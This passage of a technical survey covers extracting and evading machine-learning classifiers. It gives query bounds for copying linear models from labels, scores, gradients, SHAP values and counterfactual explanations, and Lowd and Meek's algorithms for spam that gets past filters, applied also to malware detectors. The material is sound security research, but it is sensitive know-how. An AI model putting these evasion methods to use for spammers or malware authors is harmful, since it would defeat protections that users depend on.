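A slightly better bound comes from asking how much of the sphere the guesses can serve. Each guess is good enough only for targets in a cap of radius ε around it, and 2^m such caps have to cover the sphere, so

m ≥ 1 + (d − 1)·log₂(1/ε).

Each additional feature therefore raises the minimum number of queries by log₂(1/ε), or about ten for an error of 0.001. Adapting queries to earlier answers can't lower this minimum, because it already accounts for every possible sequence of answers. An attacker who uses fewer queries must rely on luck, and if the target's direction is random, each query short of the minimum halves the best possible chance of success.

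Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025) state the same limit in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, where they say that describing a linear classifier with an error of ε takes d·log(1/ε) bits. (A halfspace is the set of inputs on one side of a hyperplane.) Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang (2015), in *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis*, credit the counting argument to a 2009 paper by Dasgupta, Kalai and Monteleoni.

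The bias counts as one more weight, so the three-feature model has a direction in four dimensions. The minimum for an error of 0.001 is 31 queries, while the line searches described earlier used 41 for similar accuracy. For the digits model, with 64 features and no bias, the minimum for an error of 0.0001 is 839 queries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed 900, which is 7 per cent more. Therefore, no new algorithm can extract the model from labels with far fewer queries.

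### Algorithms that come close to the minimum

The line searches of Lowd and Meek use one halving for each bit of each weight, plus a few queries per weight to find where to search, so their query count is already of the right order of magnitude. *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (Chen, Hassani and Karbasi, 2016) introduced dimension coupling, one of the two algorithms that Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested. Dimension coupling recovers the direction of w with d − 1 binary searches, each on a circle.

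Suppose w = (2, −1, 4) and the bias is zero. The user first submits only inputs with x₃ = 0, so the labels depend only on the first two weights. These form the vector (2, −1), which points 26.6 degrees below the x₁ axis.

| Query | Label | Remaining angles |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | positive | −90° to 90° |
| (0, 1, 0) | negative | −90° to 0° |
| (1, 1, 0) | positive | −45° to 0° |
| (0.38, 0.92, 0) | negative | −45° to −22.5° |

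Each query is perpendicular to the middle direction of the remaining range, so its label cuts the range in half. The search converges to the direction u = (0.894, −0.447, 0). Since w = 2.236u + 4e₃, where e₃ is the direction of the third feature, w lies in the plane of u and e₃, and a second search in that plane finds its direction.

Chen, Hassani and Karbasi prove that ⌈log₂(π/ε)⌉ queries are enough for each circle, where the brackets mean rounding up. For two features and an error of 0.0001, this is 15 queries, the minimum derived above. With more features, errors in one search carry over to the next. If each search has an error of at most ε, the final error is at most 5ε(d − 1). To guarantee a final error of 0.0001 with 64 features, each search therefore has to be 315 times as accurate as the final result. This takes 24 queries per search and 1,512 in total, 1.8 times the minimum.

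*Learning Halfspaces With Membership Queries* (2020) describes another near-optimal algorithm for models without a bias. Dimension coupling had a proven bound four years earlier, although the 2020 paper describes its own algorithm as the first to have one, as far as its authors know.

### Shrinking the set of possible classifiers

Each search in dimension coupling takes place in a single plane. The spectral algorithm of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, the other algorithm that Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested, works with all the weights at once. With w scaled to length 1, the weight vectors that still fit the labels form a region on a sphere, called the version space. Each label adds a linear inequality, such as x·w ≥ 0, that cuts off part of this region.

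Ideally, either label returned by a query would eliminate half of the remaining area. Each answer would then provide one full bit of information, so the number of queries would be close to the minimum. However, computing the exact area of a region bounded by many flat cuts on a high-dimensional sphere is too slow to be practical.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore replace the region with the largest ellipsoid that satisfies all the inequalities and has its centre on the sphere. Because the inequalities are linear, finding this ellipsoid is a convex problem, so a standard solver can't get stuck in a local minimum. Any query at right angles to the vector from the origin to the ellipsoid's centre divides the ellipsoid in half. Each point in the ellipsoid has an opposite point, at the same distance on the other side of the centre. The two points assign the query opposite labels, so the answer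 rules out exactly one of them.

Halving the version space's volume with each query does not ensure that the remaining weight vectors are close together. A square sheet of paper cut in half ten times in the same direction becomes a strip with about a thousandth of the area but the same length. The version space can become just as long and thin, with very different weight vectors at its two ends. The algorithm avoids this by cutting across the ellipsoid's longest axis as directly as it can with a query at right angles to the centre.

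In tests on random weight vectors with 25, 50 and 75 features, the algorithm's error after m queries was about e^(−m/(2d)). Reaching an error of ε therefore took about 2d·ln(1/ε) queries, roughly 40 per cent more than the minimum. With 25 features and an error of 0.0001, the formula gives about 460 queries. The algorithm used less than 3 per cent as many queries as uncertainty sampling, which picks a random query at right angles to the current estimate of w. Uncertainty sampling also queries where the current copy is least certain, but it ignores the shape of the remaining region.

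These results come from experiments, not a proof, and the formula is approximate. For the digits model it predicts 1,179 queries, about 30 per cent more than Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed. Finding the ellipsoid took two seconds with 100 features and 1,000 earlier queries, so computation is not an obstacle.

### Why random examples need many more labels

An attacker who has only labeled random inputs needs on the order of d/ε of them to build a copy that mislabels a share ε of inputs. This is because informative inputs become rarer as the copy improves. For example, once the labels have narrowed the threshold of a one-feature model to a hundredth of its range, about 99 in 100 random inputs fall outside that interval and reveal nothing more about the threshold.

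Each halving of the interval therefore takes about twice as many random queries as the one before, while a binary search needs only one query per halving. With more features, the predictable region again covers almost the whole input space once the copy is fairly good, so most random inputs fall in it.

Without a bias, a copy of the digits model with a geometric error of 0.0001 mislabels about 0.003 per cent of inputs drawn in random directions. Reaching that error rate takes about 2 million random examples by the d/ε formula, compared with 900 chosen queries. At Amazon's price, the random examples would cost $200 and the chosen queries 9 cents. The 2 million is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

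### Labels and scores compared in bits

Tramèr and colleagues needed about 50 times as many queries to recover a model from labels as from scores. They don't explain why, but it is probably because a label contains less information than a score. A double-precision score has 53 significant bits and a label has one. If the weights are also in double precision, d + 1 scores hold about as many bits as the d + 1 parameters, and it takes about 53 labels to replace each score.

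The close match between 50 and 53 is partly a coincidence. The label counts for the average and the largest model, 2,050 and 5,650, are both exactly 50 times the number of parameters, which suggests that 50 was one of the query budgets the attackers tried. With labels, the attacker also chooses how many bits of each weight to recover. In the running example, an accuracy of about 0.1 per cent, or ten bits, took 41 queries with labels and four with scores, a factor of about ten.

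With scores, someone who wants only a rough copy still needs one score per unknown, unless they already know something about the weights. Less precise scores narrow the gap between scores and labels because each score carries less information. A score with five decimal places, as BigML returned, carries at most 17 bits.

### Comparison with a small neural network

Attackers can also copy models that aren't linear. Vorobeychik and Li (2014) prove in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* that if an owner can efficiently learn a type of classifier, an attacker can efficiently copy the learned classifier from labelled examples. The attacker runs the same kind of learning algorithm on examples labelled by the owner's classifier. This is easier than the owner's task because at least one classifier of that type, the owner's, fits the labels perfectly.

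"Efficiently" here allows the number of examples to grow as any polynomial in 1/ε, which is much faster than the log(1/ε) growth possible with chosen queries for linear classifiers. Vorobeychik and Li also point out that a practical learning algorithm may stop in a local minimum, where no small change to the parameters helps even though a better setting exists elsewhere.

Unlike fitting a softmax model, fitting a copy of the small neural networks that Tramèr and colleagues attacked can get stuck in a local minimum. Such a network combines the features into 20 hidden units, each with a non-linear step, and then applies a softmax model to the units' outputs. For the census data, with 105 features and five classes, it has 20 × 106 + 5 × 21 = 2,225 parameters. The attackers saw all five class probabilities and fitted copies to them.

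| Target | Parameters | Queries | Agreement on uniformly drawn inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax model | 530 | 530 | 100% |
| Network | 2,225 | 1,112 | 94.32% |
| Network | 2,225 | 2,225 | 97.23% |
| Network | 2,225 | 4,450 | 99.82% |
| Network | 2,225 | 11,125 | 99.99% |

One query per parameter was enough for the softmax model, but the network took five per parameter to reach 99.99 per cent. With log-ratios, 106 queries would have been enough for the softmax model. The network took about 100 times that number, although it has only four times as many parameters.

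The reason is more likely to be difficulty in solving the equations than a lack of information. Each answer contains five probabilities that add up to 1, so 2,225 queries give 8,900 independent equations, four times as many as there are unknowns. Tramèr and colleagues note that the network's loss, unlike that of a softmax model with a penalty on large weights, can have local minima. The fitting may also have ended too early, since they stopped it after 1,000 passes through the data. With 11,125 queries, it converged after 490 passes and took about half as long as with 2,225, so the extra answers seem to have made the solution easier to find.

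The gap also appears when queries return only labels. At 100 queries per parameter, copies of the networks agreed with their targets on 98.24 per cent of uniformly drawn inputs, while copies of the softmax models exceeded 99.9 per cent. For the networks, searching for the boundary gave little advantage over random inputs. This would be expected if the boundary bends, because finding one point on it then gives little information about where the rest lies. The later attacks on neural networks described in the previous section had to follow the boundary from one flat piece to the next.

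### What the query counts leave out

The 9-cent price of extracting the digits model, a linear classifier, covers only the queries. That figure holds only if the service accepts any input the user submits and the user knows which features the weights act on.

According to Wang and Dughmi, researchers long considered made-up queries impractical because they may be unnatural or hard to interpret. This is a serious problem when a person has to label them, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that it matters less when an automated system does, because the system can score a meaningless list of numbers as easily as a real record. A lender that checks applications before scoring them could still reject inputs the search needs, such as a negative income.

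An attacker limited to realistic records can try to choose the most informative ones from a large collection, but how well this works depends on where the boundary lies. *Analysis of Perceptron-Based Active Learning* (Dasgupta, Kalai and Monteleoni, 2009) gives an algorithm that needs only about d·log(1/ε) labels when the inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere and the boundary passes through the centre, dividing them equally. The algorithm processes random inputs one at a time and selects which ones to query. This reduces only the number of labels, and the attacker still needs a collection whose size grows in proportion to 1/ε.

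If one class is rare, choosing which inputs to label from a fixed collection hardly helps. Diakonikolas and colleagues study inputs drawn from a normal distribution, with a share p in the rarer class. They prove that an attacker who picks from m such inputs needs on the order of d/(p·log m) labels, ignoring smaller factors, to get the error below p/2. This is barely better than labelling inputs at random unless m grows exponentially with d, the number of features. In high dimensions, two random inputs are almost always nearly at right angles, so finding one rare example hardly helps find the next. An attacker who has to use real records could therefore need many more queries to copy fraud filters and credit models, where most records fall in one class.

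When the attacker can choose inputs freely, the same paper's algorithm needs only about 1/p queries to find examples of the rare class, plus a number proportional to d times a power of log(1/ε). An attacker who already has a few random examples of the rare class can skip the search. Spammers are often in this position, since they have plenty of blocked messages and can easily write an innocent one.

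An attacker may also not know which features the model uses. The d in these formulas is the number of features that the weights act on, which can be far larger than the number of fields on the form. Some services in 2016 could combine fields, so that two fields with 100 categories each became 10,000 features, one for every pair. At Amazon's price, 10,000 queries with scores cost only a dollar, but the attacker first has to discover that the service combines the fields. Tramèr and colleagues expected that attackers could work out such combinations, especially with some statistics about the training data and permission to leave fields blank, but they did not test this.

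## Boolean features: evasion without full recovery

Line searches don't work on a filter that uses only yes/no features, such as whether a message contains a particular word. The possible inputs are the 2^d corners of a d-dimensional cube, and the decision boundary can pass between the corners without coming near any of them.

Suppose a filter has three Boolean features, each with a weight of 10, and blocks messages that total more than 15. The possible totals are 0, 10, 20 and 30, so every message is at least 5 points from the boundary. Small changes to the weights leave every label the same, so labels can't determine the weights exactly. Exact recovery therefore requires only the right label on all 2^d inputs, where d is the number of features. Even that can take an infeasible number of queries, but a spammer needs only one good message that gets through, which is much easier to find.

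### Deciding whether a feature matters

Two queries are enough to test whether a weight is zero when features are continuous, but a yes/no feature can have a non-zero weight and still never affect a label. Such a feature affects the label only if it has a sign witness, a pair of inputs that differ in that feature alone and get different labels.

Lowd and Meek prove (Theorem 5.3) that deciding whether a feature has a sign witness is NP-complete. Two queries are enough to check a proposed witness, but no known method decides quickly in every case whether one exists. The proof reduces the subset-sum problem to this one. Subset-sum is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to a target.

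For example, the subset-sum problem with numbers 3, 5 and 9 and target 12 corresponds to a filter that has weights 3, 5, 9 and 0.5 and blocks totals above 12. The fourth feature adds only 0.5, so it changes the label only if the other three total more than 11.5 and at most 12. Their weights are whole numbers, so that total must be exactly 12. Since 3 + 9 = 12, a witness exists: the filter passes (1, 0, 1, 0) and blocks (1, 0, 1, 1). If the target and threshold were 13, no subset would sum to 13 and the fourth feature would never change the label. A fast way to test whether a feature can change the label would therefore also solve every subset-sum problem quickly.

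The theorem concerns computing time, not the number of queries. Even the filter's owner, who can read all the weights, faces the same problem. The problem is hard only when the weights have many digits. On a scorecard with whole-number points between 0 and 100, the other features can reach at most 100d + 1 totals, so the owner can list them all and check whether any is close enough to the threshold.

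### How many labels exact recovery can take

A different argument shows that exact recovery can take exponentially many queries, even for an attacker with unlimited computing time. Let d be even, and consider a filter that blocks every input with more than d/2 ones, blocks a single input z with exactly d/2 ones, and passes everything else.

This filter is linear. Each feature that is on in z has weight d + 1, each other feature has weight d, and the threshold is d²/2 + d/2 − 1/2. The total for z is then 1/2 above the threshold. Any other input with d/2 ones includes at least one feature of weight d, so its total is below the threshold. Inputs with more than d/2 ones have totals of at least d²/2 + d, which is above the threshold, and inputs with fewer than d/2 ones stay below it. For example, with four features and z = (1, 1, 0, 0), the weights are (5, 5, 4, 4) and the threshold is 9.5. The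 total for z is 10, while (1, 0, 1, 0) gets 9 and (0, 1, 1, 1) gets 13.

Each choice of z gives a different filter, but all these filters agree on every input that doesn't have exactly d/2 ones. So the attacker can learn about z only by testing inputs with d/2 ones, and each "pass" rules out just one candidate. In the worst case, the attacker has to test all but one of the candidates.

| Features (d) | Possible filters | Queries in the worst case |
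|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 20 | 184,756 | 184,755 |
| 100 | about 10²⁹ | about 10²⁹ |

*Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017) states the counting argument from the previous section for exact recovery in general. For 20 features, the argument gives a minimum of only 18 queries. Eighteen would be enough if each label could eliminate half the candidates, but no input here does that.

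Approximate recovery is unaffected, because any two of these filters disagree on only two inputs (out of 1,048,576 with 20 features). Without making any queries, an attacker can guess that the filter blocks every input with more than ten ones and be wrong about only one input.

Exact recovery is easier when the weights are small and none is negative. *Learning Boolean Halfspaces with Small Weights from Membership Queries* (Abasi, Abdi and Bshouty, 2014) gives an algorithm for d features with whole-number weights from 0 to t. It takes d^O(t) queries, where O(t) means at most a constant times t. The known minimum is about d^t, so the method is useful only for very small t. With 100 features and weights up to 10, the minimum is around 10²⁰ queries.

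They also cite a result by Abboud and colleagues that allowing weights of −1, 0 and 1 raises the number of queries needed to nearly 2^d. For example, if the features that are on in z have weight 1 and all others have weight −1, a suitable threshold blocks only z, so the attacker may have to try almost all 2^d inputs to find it.

But a spammer usually starts with a blocked message, which in this second example is z itself. Lowd and Meek show that, given one blocked message, it is easy to recover any filter that requires a particular combination of words to be present or absent. If a filter blocks messages that contain "free" and "offer" but not "meeting", the spammer takes a blocked message and changes one word at a time. The message gets through exactly when the changed word is one of those three, so d queries reveal the whole rule. The filters with d/2 ones don't have this weakness, because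 they all block the input of all ones and pass the input of all zeros.

### The cheapest message that gets through

Lowd and Meek call the search for this message adversarial classifier reverse engineering, although it doesn't require recovering the classifier. If xᵃ is the spammer's ideal message, which the filter blocks, the cost of any other message x is

a(x) = Σ aᵢ|xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|, where every aᵢ is positive.

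The cost of changing feature i by one unit is aᵢ. For example, removing the product's name would probably have a higher cost than removing most other words. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any message that gets through. An attack succeeds within a factor k if it finds a message that gets through and whose cost is at most k times this minimum. The attack must use a number of queries polynomial in d and in the number of digits needed to write down the classifier and the two starting messages.

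Evasion can be much easier than exact recovery. Suppose a spammer faces one of the 184,756 filters above on 20 features, and the ideal message has all 20 on. If every change counts equally, the best message is the one that gets through with the fewest changes, which here means switching off ten features. The spammer tries any message with ten features off. If the filter blocks it, that message must be z, so any other message with ten features off will get through. One query is enough to find a best message, while identifying the filter can take 184,755.

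Some filters are also hard to evade. If a non-linear filter passes only two messages and the spammer knows the higher-cost one, the spammer can find the other only by a lucky guess or an exponential search. This cannot happen with a linear filter, at least for the costs in Lowd and Meek's theorems.

With continuous features, the spammer needs to change only one. Changing feature i moves the total by |wᵢ|/aᵢ per unit of cost, so the best choice is the feature with the highest ratio. In the three-feature model with weights (2, −1, 4), that was x₃ when all changes cost the same. If changing x₃ instead costs 5 per unit and the other features cost 1, the ratios are 2, 1 and 0.8. The best way to get (1, 1, 1) past the filter is then to lower x₁ by one unit, at a cost of 1. Lowering x₃ by half a unit would cost 2.5.

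Theorem 5.2 turns this into an attack that comes within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum cost. The spammer estimates the weights by line search, picks the feature with the best estimated ratio, and runs a final line search along it from the ideal message. The weight search needs a limit below which it treats a weight as zero, and the spammer can set that limit from the costs. If the highest cost of changing a feature is ten times the lowest, a feature whose weight is less than a tenth of the largest can't have the best ratio, so the spammer can ignore it.

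### Dropping and swapping words

With yes/no features, a spammer can add or remove each word only once, so one change is often not enough and the spammer needs a set of changes that together bring the total below the threshold. If the changes have different costs, finding the lowest-cost set is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard even for someone who knows all the weights. Lowd and Meek therefore assume that every change costs the same, so the cost is the number of words changed.

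Their algorithm starts with a message that gets through and lists its differences from the ideal message. It then shortens the list in two ways:

- It undoes one change and keeps the shorter list if the message still gets through.
- It replaces two changes with a single new one, again keeping the result if the message gets through.

Each success removes one change from the list. The algorithm stops when neither step works any more.

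Suppose the spammer's ideal message scores 5 points too high, and five possible word changes would lower the score by 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 points. The starting message uses the three 2-point changes, for a reduction of 6. Undoing any one of them cuts the reduction to 4, so the filter blocks the message. Replacing two of them with a 3-point change gives a reduction of 3 + 2 = 5, and the message gets through. No single change lowers the score by 5, so these two changes are optimal.

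If the message were 6 points too high, the algorithm would get stuck with three changes when two would be enough. The three 2-point changes total exactly 6 points, and swapping two of them for a 3-point change would reduce the total to 5. To find the best solution, which is the two 3-point changes, the algorithm would have to replace all three changes at once.

Theorem 5.4 guarantees that the result is within a factor of 2 of the minimum. To see why, suppose the current list has n changes, that m other changes would also be enough, and that n is at least 2m. Let u be the reduction needed and R the total reduction from the current list, so R is at least u. The two least helpful changes on the list contribute at most 2R/n together, which is at most R/m. The most helpful of the m other changes contributes at least u/m. After swapping the two for the one, the reduction is at least

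R − R/m + u/m = R(1 − 1/m) + u/m ≥ u,

so the message still gets through. The algorithm tries every such swap, so it can't stop while n is 2m or more. If the two lists share some changes, the same argument applies to the rest.

The guarantee can't be much better than this. Suppose a message scores 190 points too high, and the spammer has nineteen 10-point changes and ten 19-point changes available. If the algorithm starts with the nineteen 10-point changes, replacing any two of them with one 19-point change lowers the score by only 189 points in total. The algorithm therefore stops at 19 changes, although the ten 19-point changes would be enough.

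The algorithm only compares the changes on its list with possible replacements. It never learns all the weights, or even all their signs, which Theorem 5.3 shows can be hard to determine. But with 1,000 words to choose from, a single pass that tries every replacement for every pair of changes could take up to 74 million queries.

### The attack on two spam filters

Lowd and Meek tested a faster version on two spam filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model. Both used almost 290,000 yes/no features and were trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that volunteers had labelled as spam or legitimate when they received them. They set the thresholds so that each filter blocked 10 per cent of the legitimate messages in the test set. They thought the 10 per cent figure overstated the real error rate, because the volunteers labelled their mail inconsistently.

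The faster version doesn't retry changes that have failed. It also divides the current changes into pairs and tests only those pairs for replacement. This is enough because the proof requires only one pair that is no more helpful than average, and at least one of these pairs must be. With 100 changes, the algorithm tests 50 pairs instead of 4,950. If the number of changes is odd, it uses a second pairing that leaves out a different change.

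The simulated spammer did not know the filters' full list of features and could use only words from one of three lists: 23,000 English dictionary words, the 1,000 most common English words in the training data, or 1,000 random English words. Each word added or disguised counted as one change. The researchers ran the attack 1,000 times for each filter and word list, each time starting from one spam message and one legitimate message. They knew the filters' weights, so they could compute the true minimum number of changes for comparison.

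| Word list | Filter | Median words changed | Most words changed | Median cost relative to minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 723 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 49 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 761 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 72 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
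| Random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 759 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 64 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The worst ratio was 1.5 in all six settings, below the guaranteed limit of 2. It probably came from small cases like the one above, where the algorithm stops at three changes but two are enough.

A message with a low ratio may still be unusable. Some spam needed more than 700 changes to get past the naive Bayes filter, and a spammer might well give up on such a message. More of the maximum entropy filter's weights were large, so spam needed fewer changes to get past it, and the algorithm had fewer changes to try to remove.

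The results also exclude runs in which the attack found no sign witness for any feature, which made up 16.3 per cent of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6 per cent against maximum entropy. At this stage, the spammer could swap words only in the body of the messages, and other features sometimes determined the label regardless of the body. Lowd and Meek suggest changing the subject line as well, or starting from a different pair of messages.

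Most spammers would do better with a short word list. The list of 1,000 common words required about a tenth as many queries as the dictionary, and the median message needed only 2 more changes for maximum entropy and 11 more for naive Bayes. At one test message per second, 10,000 queries take less than three hours, while 261,000 take three days. In a poster on the same work, Lowd and Meek call the number of queries reasonable and suggest running them in parallel.

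A mail provider might notice so many test messages. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues point out in *Classifier Evasion* that more queries arouse more suspicion, and that attackers respond by opening several accounts or querying more slowly. Lowd and Meek did not design their algorithm to minimize queries, and they say domain knowledge can reduce the number considerably.

### Malware detectors

Researchers still study the same problem for malware detectors, many of which use yes/no features. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) looks for the fewest feature changes that make a malicious program pass as harmless. This is Lowd and Meek's cost function with every change counted as 1. The paper calls the problem intractable to solve directly and replaces the count of changes with a smooth approximation. Its method needs the detector's logits as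 well as its labels.

Malware authors also have less freedom than spammers, since a change may break the program. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) uses one data set with 16,978 features, all of them 0 or 1, and another in which only 17 of 2,381 features can safely change. It assumes attackers can add things to a program, such as extra calls to the operating system, but not remove them.

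Lowd and Meek's algorithm still works under such limits if the attacker tries only the permitted changes. The set of changes it finds is then at most twice as large as the smallest permitted set that evades the classifier. But the attacker must start with a set of permitted changes that already evades the classifier, which may be hard to find when so few features can change.

### Filters with one convex region

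*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the continuous result to many non-linear filters. The extended result requires only that either the blocked inputs or the passed inputs form a convex region. In a linear classifier, both do. An anomaly detector that passes everything inside a sphere and blocks the rest also meets the condition.

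Suppose the blocked region is convex and the cost is the weighted sum of absolute changes, as before. The inputs that cost at most C form a diamond-shaped region around the ideal message. Each of its 2d corners raises or lowers a single feature. If the filter blocks all the corners, it also blocks everything between them, so the minimum cost is above C. If it allows any corner, the minimum cost is at most C. The attacker can therefore search for the minimum cost by querying the corners, without working out where the boundary is.

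For the three-feature model, suppose all features have equal costs and the attacker knows that the minimum cost of getting (1, 1, 1) past the filter is between 0.25 and 1. The attacker next tests 0.5, the geometric mean of these bounds. Lowering x₃ by 0.5 brings the total to 0, so that corner gets through and the upper bound drops to 0.5. At the following test, with a cost of 0.354, the filter blocks all six corners, so the minimum must be above 0.354, and further tests converge on 0.5.

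If the first upper limit is 1,000 times the lower one, ten rounds bring the result within 1 per cent of the minimum, using at most 20d queries. The attacker can often use fewer by dropping every direction that is still blocked at a cost where another succeeds. A refined version tests one direction several steps ahead before trying the rest, which lowers the maximum in this example to 18d + 10 queries. For linear classifiers, the search does not clearly need fewer queries than estimating the weights, which took about 15 queries per weight in the earlier example. Its main advantage is that it also works when the boundary is curved.

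For linear classifiers, Nelson and colleagues also suggest searching only in the directions that lead from the ideal message towards the known message that gets through. This can miss the best feature. Suppose the ideal message is again (1, 1, 1) and the known message is (−9, 1, 2), which has a total of −14. The known message has a higher x₃ than the ideal message, so the attacker would only try raising x₃. The smallest change that gets through is to lower x₃ by 0.5, and the best alternative, lowering x₁ by 1, is twice as large.

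Evasion is harder if the passed region is the convex one, as with the spherical anomaly detector. The passing input closest to the one the attacker wants to submit may then lie between the corners of the diamond, so testing the corners isn't enough. Nelson and colleagues instead take random walks through the passed region and repeatedly cut away the part farther from the attacker's preferred input. This takes on the order of d⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, or about 10 billion for 100 features, so the method is mainly of theoretical interest.

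The number of queries needed also depends on how distance from the ideal message is measured. If the blocked region is convex and the measure is straight-line distance, getting within a fixed percentage of the minimum can take exponentially many queries. Blocked points at equal distances from the ideal message enclose a region with flat sides, and a ball of the same radius bulges out past those sides. Closing the gaps requires queries in a huge number of directions. For 100 features and an error of 10 per cent, the paper's formula gives more than 10³⁷ queries. A linear classifier is much easier to evade, even with this measure, because an attacker who has estimated the weights can move straight towards the boundary.

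### When recovery is harder than evasion

According to *Classifier Evasion*, recovering a linear classifier takes the same order of queries as evading it, but recovery is strictly harder for convex regions in general. Learning the boundary of a convex region can take exponentially many queries, while finding a low-cost way to evade it can take only polynomially many for suitable cost functions. Nelson and colleagues ask whether recovery is still as easy as evasion for some class of classifiers between the linear and the convex.

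Their statement about linear classifiers assumes continuous features. With Boolean features, exact recovery can be exponentially harder than evasion even for linear classifiers, as the filters that single out one input with d/2 ones show.

This is consistent with Vorobeychik and Li's earlier result that an attacker can efficiently copy any classifier its owner could efficiently learn. Their copy only has to agree with the target on nearly all inputs of the kind the target normally receives. They tested this on Enron emails by training a naive Bayes filter and a support vector machine, then training copies on the filters' outputs. Copying worked for both, and better for the support vector machine.

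Such a copy may not be enough for a spammer. Even if it classifies 99.9 per cent of ordinary mail correctly, it can still misclassify a message with thirty unrelated words added, because that message doesn't look like ordinary mail. The spammer can use the copy to choose promising changes, but should test the result on the real filter.

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) studies how many queries an attacker needs to find evading versions of a given share of inputs, rather than of a single message. It derives a lower bound on this number from the entropy of the classifier's decision boundary, which measures how uncertain the boundary's position is. An attacker with unlimited queries knows the classifier exactly, so Głuch and Urbanke treat attacks with and without access to the model as two ends of one scale.

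## What explanations reveal about the weights

A confidence score is a single number, but an explanation can contain one number for each of the model's features. One explanation can therefore be enough to recover a linear classifier.

### Gradients

One common explanation is the gradient of the score, which lists how fast the score changes as each feature increases. For image classifiers, developers often display the gradient as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that affect the score most.

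The slope of the logistic function at a score of p is p(1 − p), so the gradient of a logistic regression's score is p(1 − p)·w. A user who sees both the score and the gradient can divide the gradient by p(1 − p) to get w, then subtract w·x from the logit of the score to get the bias β. In the three-feature model with weights (2, −1, 4) and bias −3, the input (0, 0, 0) has a score of 0.0474 and a gradient of (0.0904, −0.0452, 0.1807). Dividing the gradient by 0.0452 gives the weights, and the logit of the score is the bias because w·x is zero. One query that returns the score and gradient therefore replaces the four queries needed with scores alone.

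In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) give this formula for a model without a bias. For images with 784 pixels, one gradient and one score replace 784 scores. They also tested a softmax model of handwritten digits. One query with gradients was enough to make a copy as accurate as the original, while making the copy without gradients took about 1,000 times as many queries.

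The softmax result follows from the log-ratios used earlier. The gradient of ln(pᵢ/p₁) is wᵢ − w₁ at every input, so the probabilities and gradients of all classes at one input determine everything a user can learn about the model.

Services may process the gradient before showing it. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradients at many noisy copies of the input to produce a cleaner picture. Milli and colleagues found that smoothing made practically no difference to the attack. For logistic regression, this is because every gradient is a multiple of w, so their average is too. The user then knows the direction of w and can find its length and the bias from two precise scores.

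The attack fails at inputs such as (0, 0, 10). The running model's score there rounds to exactly 1, so a gradient computed from that score is zero.

Gradients also help recover some models that aren't linear. A neural network with one layer of h ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, is linear within each of many regions of its input space. Milli and colleagues use gradients to recover such a network with about h·log h queries, regardless of the number of features d, while using only scores takes on the order of d·h queries. They describe the explanation service in these attacks as hypothetical.

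SHAP, another popular method, divides a model's output among the features. For a linear regression with independent features, feature i's share is wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ), where mᵢ is the feature's average. Subtracting one explanation from another cancels the averages, so the explanations of two inputs that differ in every feature reveal all the weights. This also works for logistic regression if the service applies SHAP to the logit.

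In *SoK*, a review of 25 attacks that exploit explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) describe their earlier attack AUTOLYCUS, which uses SHAP less directly. It uses explanations to choose which features to vary in the next query, then trains a copy of the model on the labels. After 100 queries, the copy closely matched a logistic regression on breast cancer data. That is many more than two queries, but the attack also works on decision trees and doesn't need exact SHAP values.

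### When one counterfactual is enough

For a linear classifier, a counterfactual explanation (the nearest input with the other decision) lies on the decision boundary.

If the service measures straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the shortest path to the boundary is perpendicular to it. The weight vector w is also perpendicular to the boundary, so the change from the input to the counterfactual points along w or directly against it. From (0, 0, 0), the running model's counterfactual is (2, −1, 4)/7. The user takes these three numbers as the weights. Since the counterfactual lies on the boundary, the bias must be −(4 + 1 + 16)/49 = −3/7. All four parameters are a seventh of the true ones, so the recovered boundary is exactly right.

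The user also needs one label to tell which side of the boundary is positive, and someone who asks why an application failed already has one. Explanations, like labels, don't reveal the length of w.

Otto and colleagues prove that one counterfactual is enough to recover the boundary for any distance that is a differentiable norm, which roughly means that the points at a fixed distance from an input form a smooth surface. A ball that grows around the input first touches the boundary at the counterfactual. The boundary must be tangent to the ball there, and a smooth ball has only one tangent plane at each point, so the user can work out the boundary from the ball's shape and the counterfactual.

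The user does need to know the shape of the distance function. Suppose a lender counts changes to x₃ twice as much, measuring distance as √(Δ₁² + Δ₂² + 4Δ₃²), where Δᵢ is the change in feature i. The counterfactual from (0, 0, 0) is now (2, −1, 1)/3. Multiplying the third change by 4 gives (2, −1, 4)/3, which has the same direction as the true weights. A user who assumed Euclidean distance would get weights of (2, −1, 1), which are 37 degrees off.

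### Distances with corners

Two other common distances, ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute changes) and ℓ∞ (the largest single change), reveal less. Their balls are a diamond and a cube, which usually touch the boundary at a corner. Many planes can pass through a corner without cutting into the ball, so the point of contact does not determine the boundary.

| Input | Counterfactual, ℓ1 | Counterfactual, ℓ∞ |
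|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.75) | (3, −3, 3)/7 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0.25) | (8, −1, 1)/7 |
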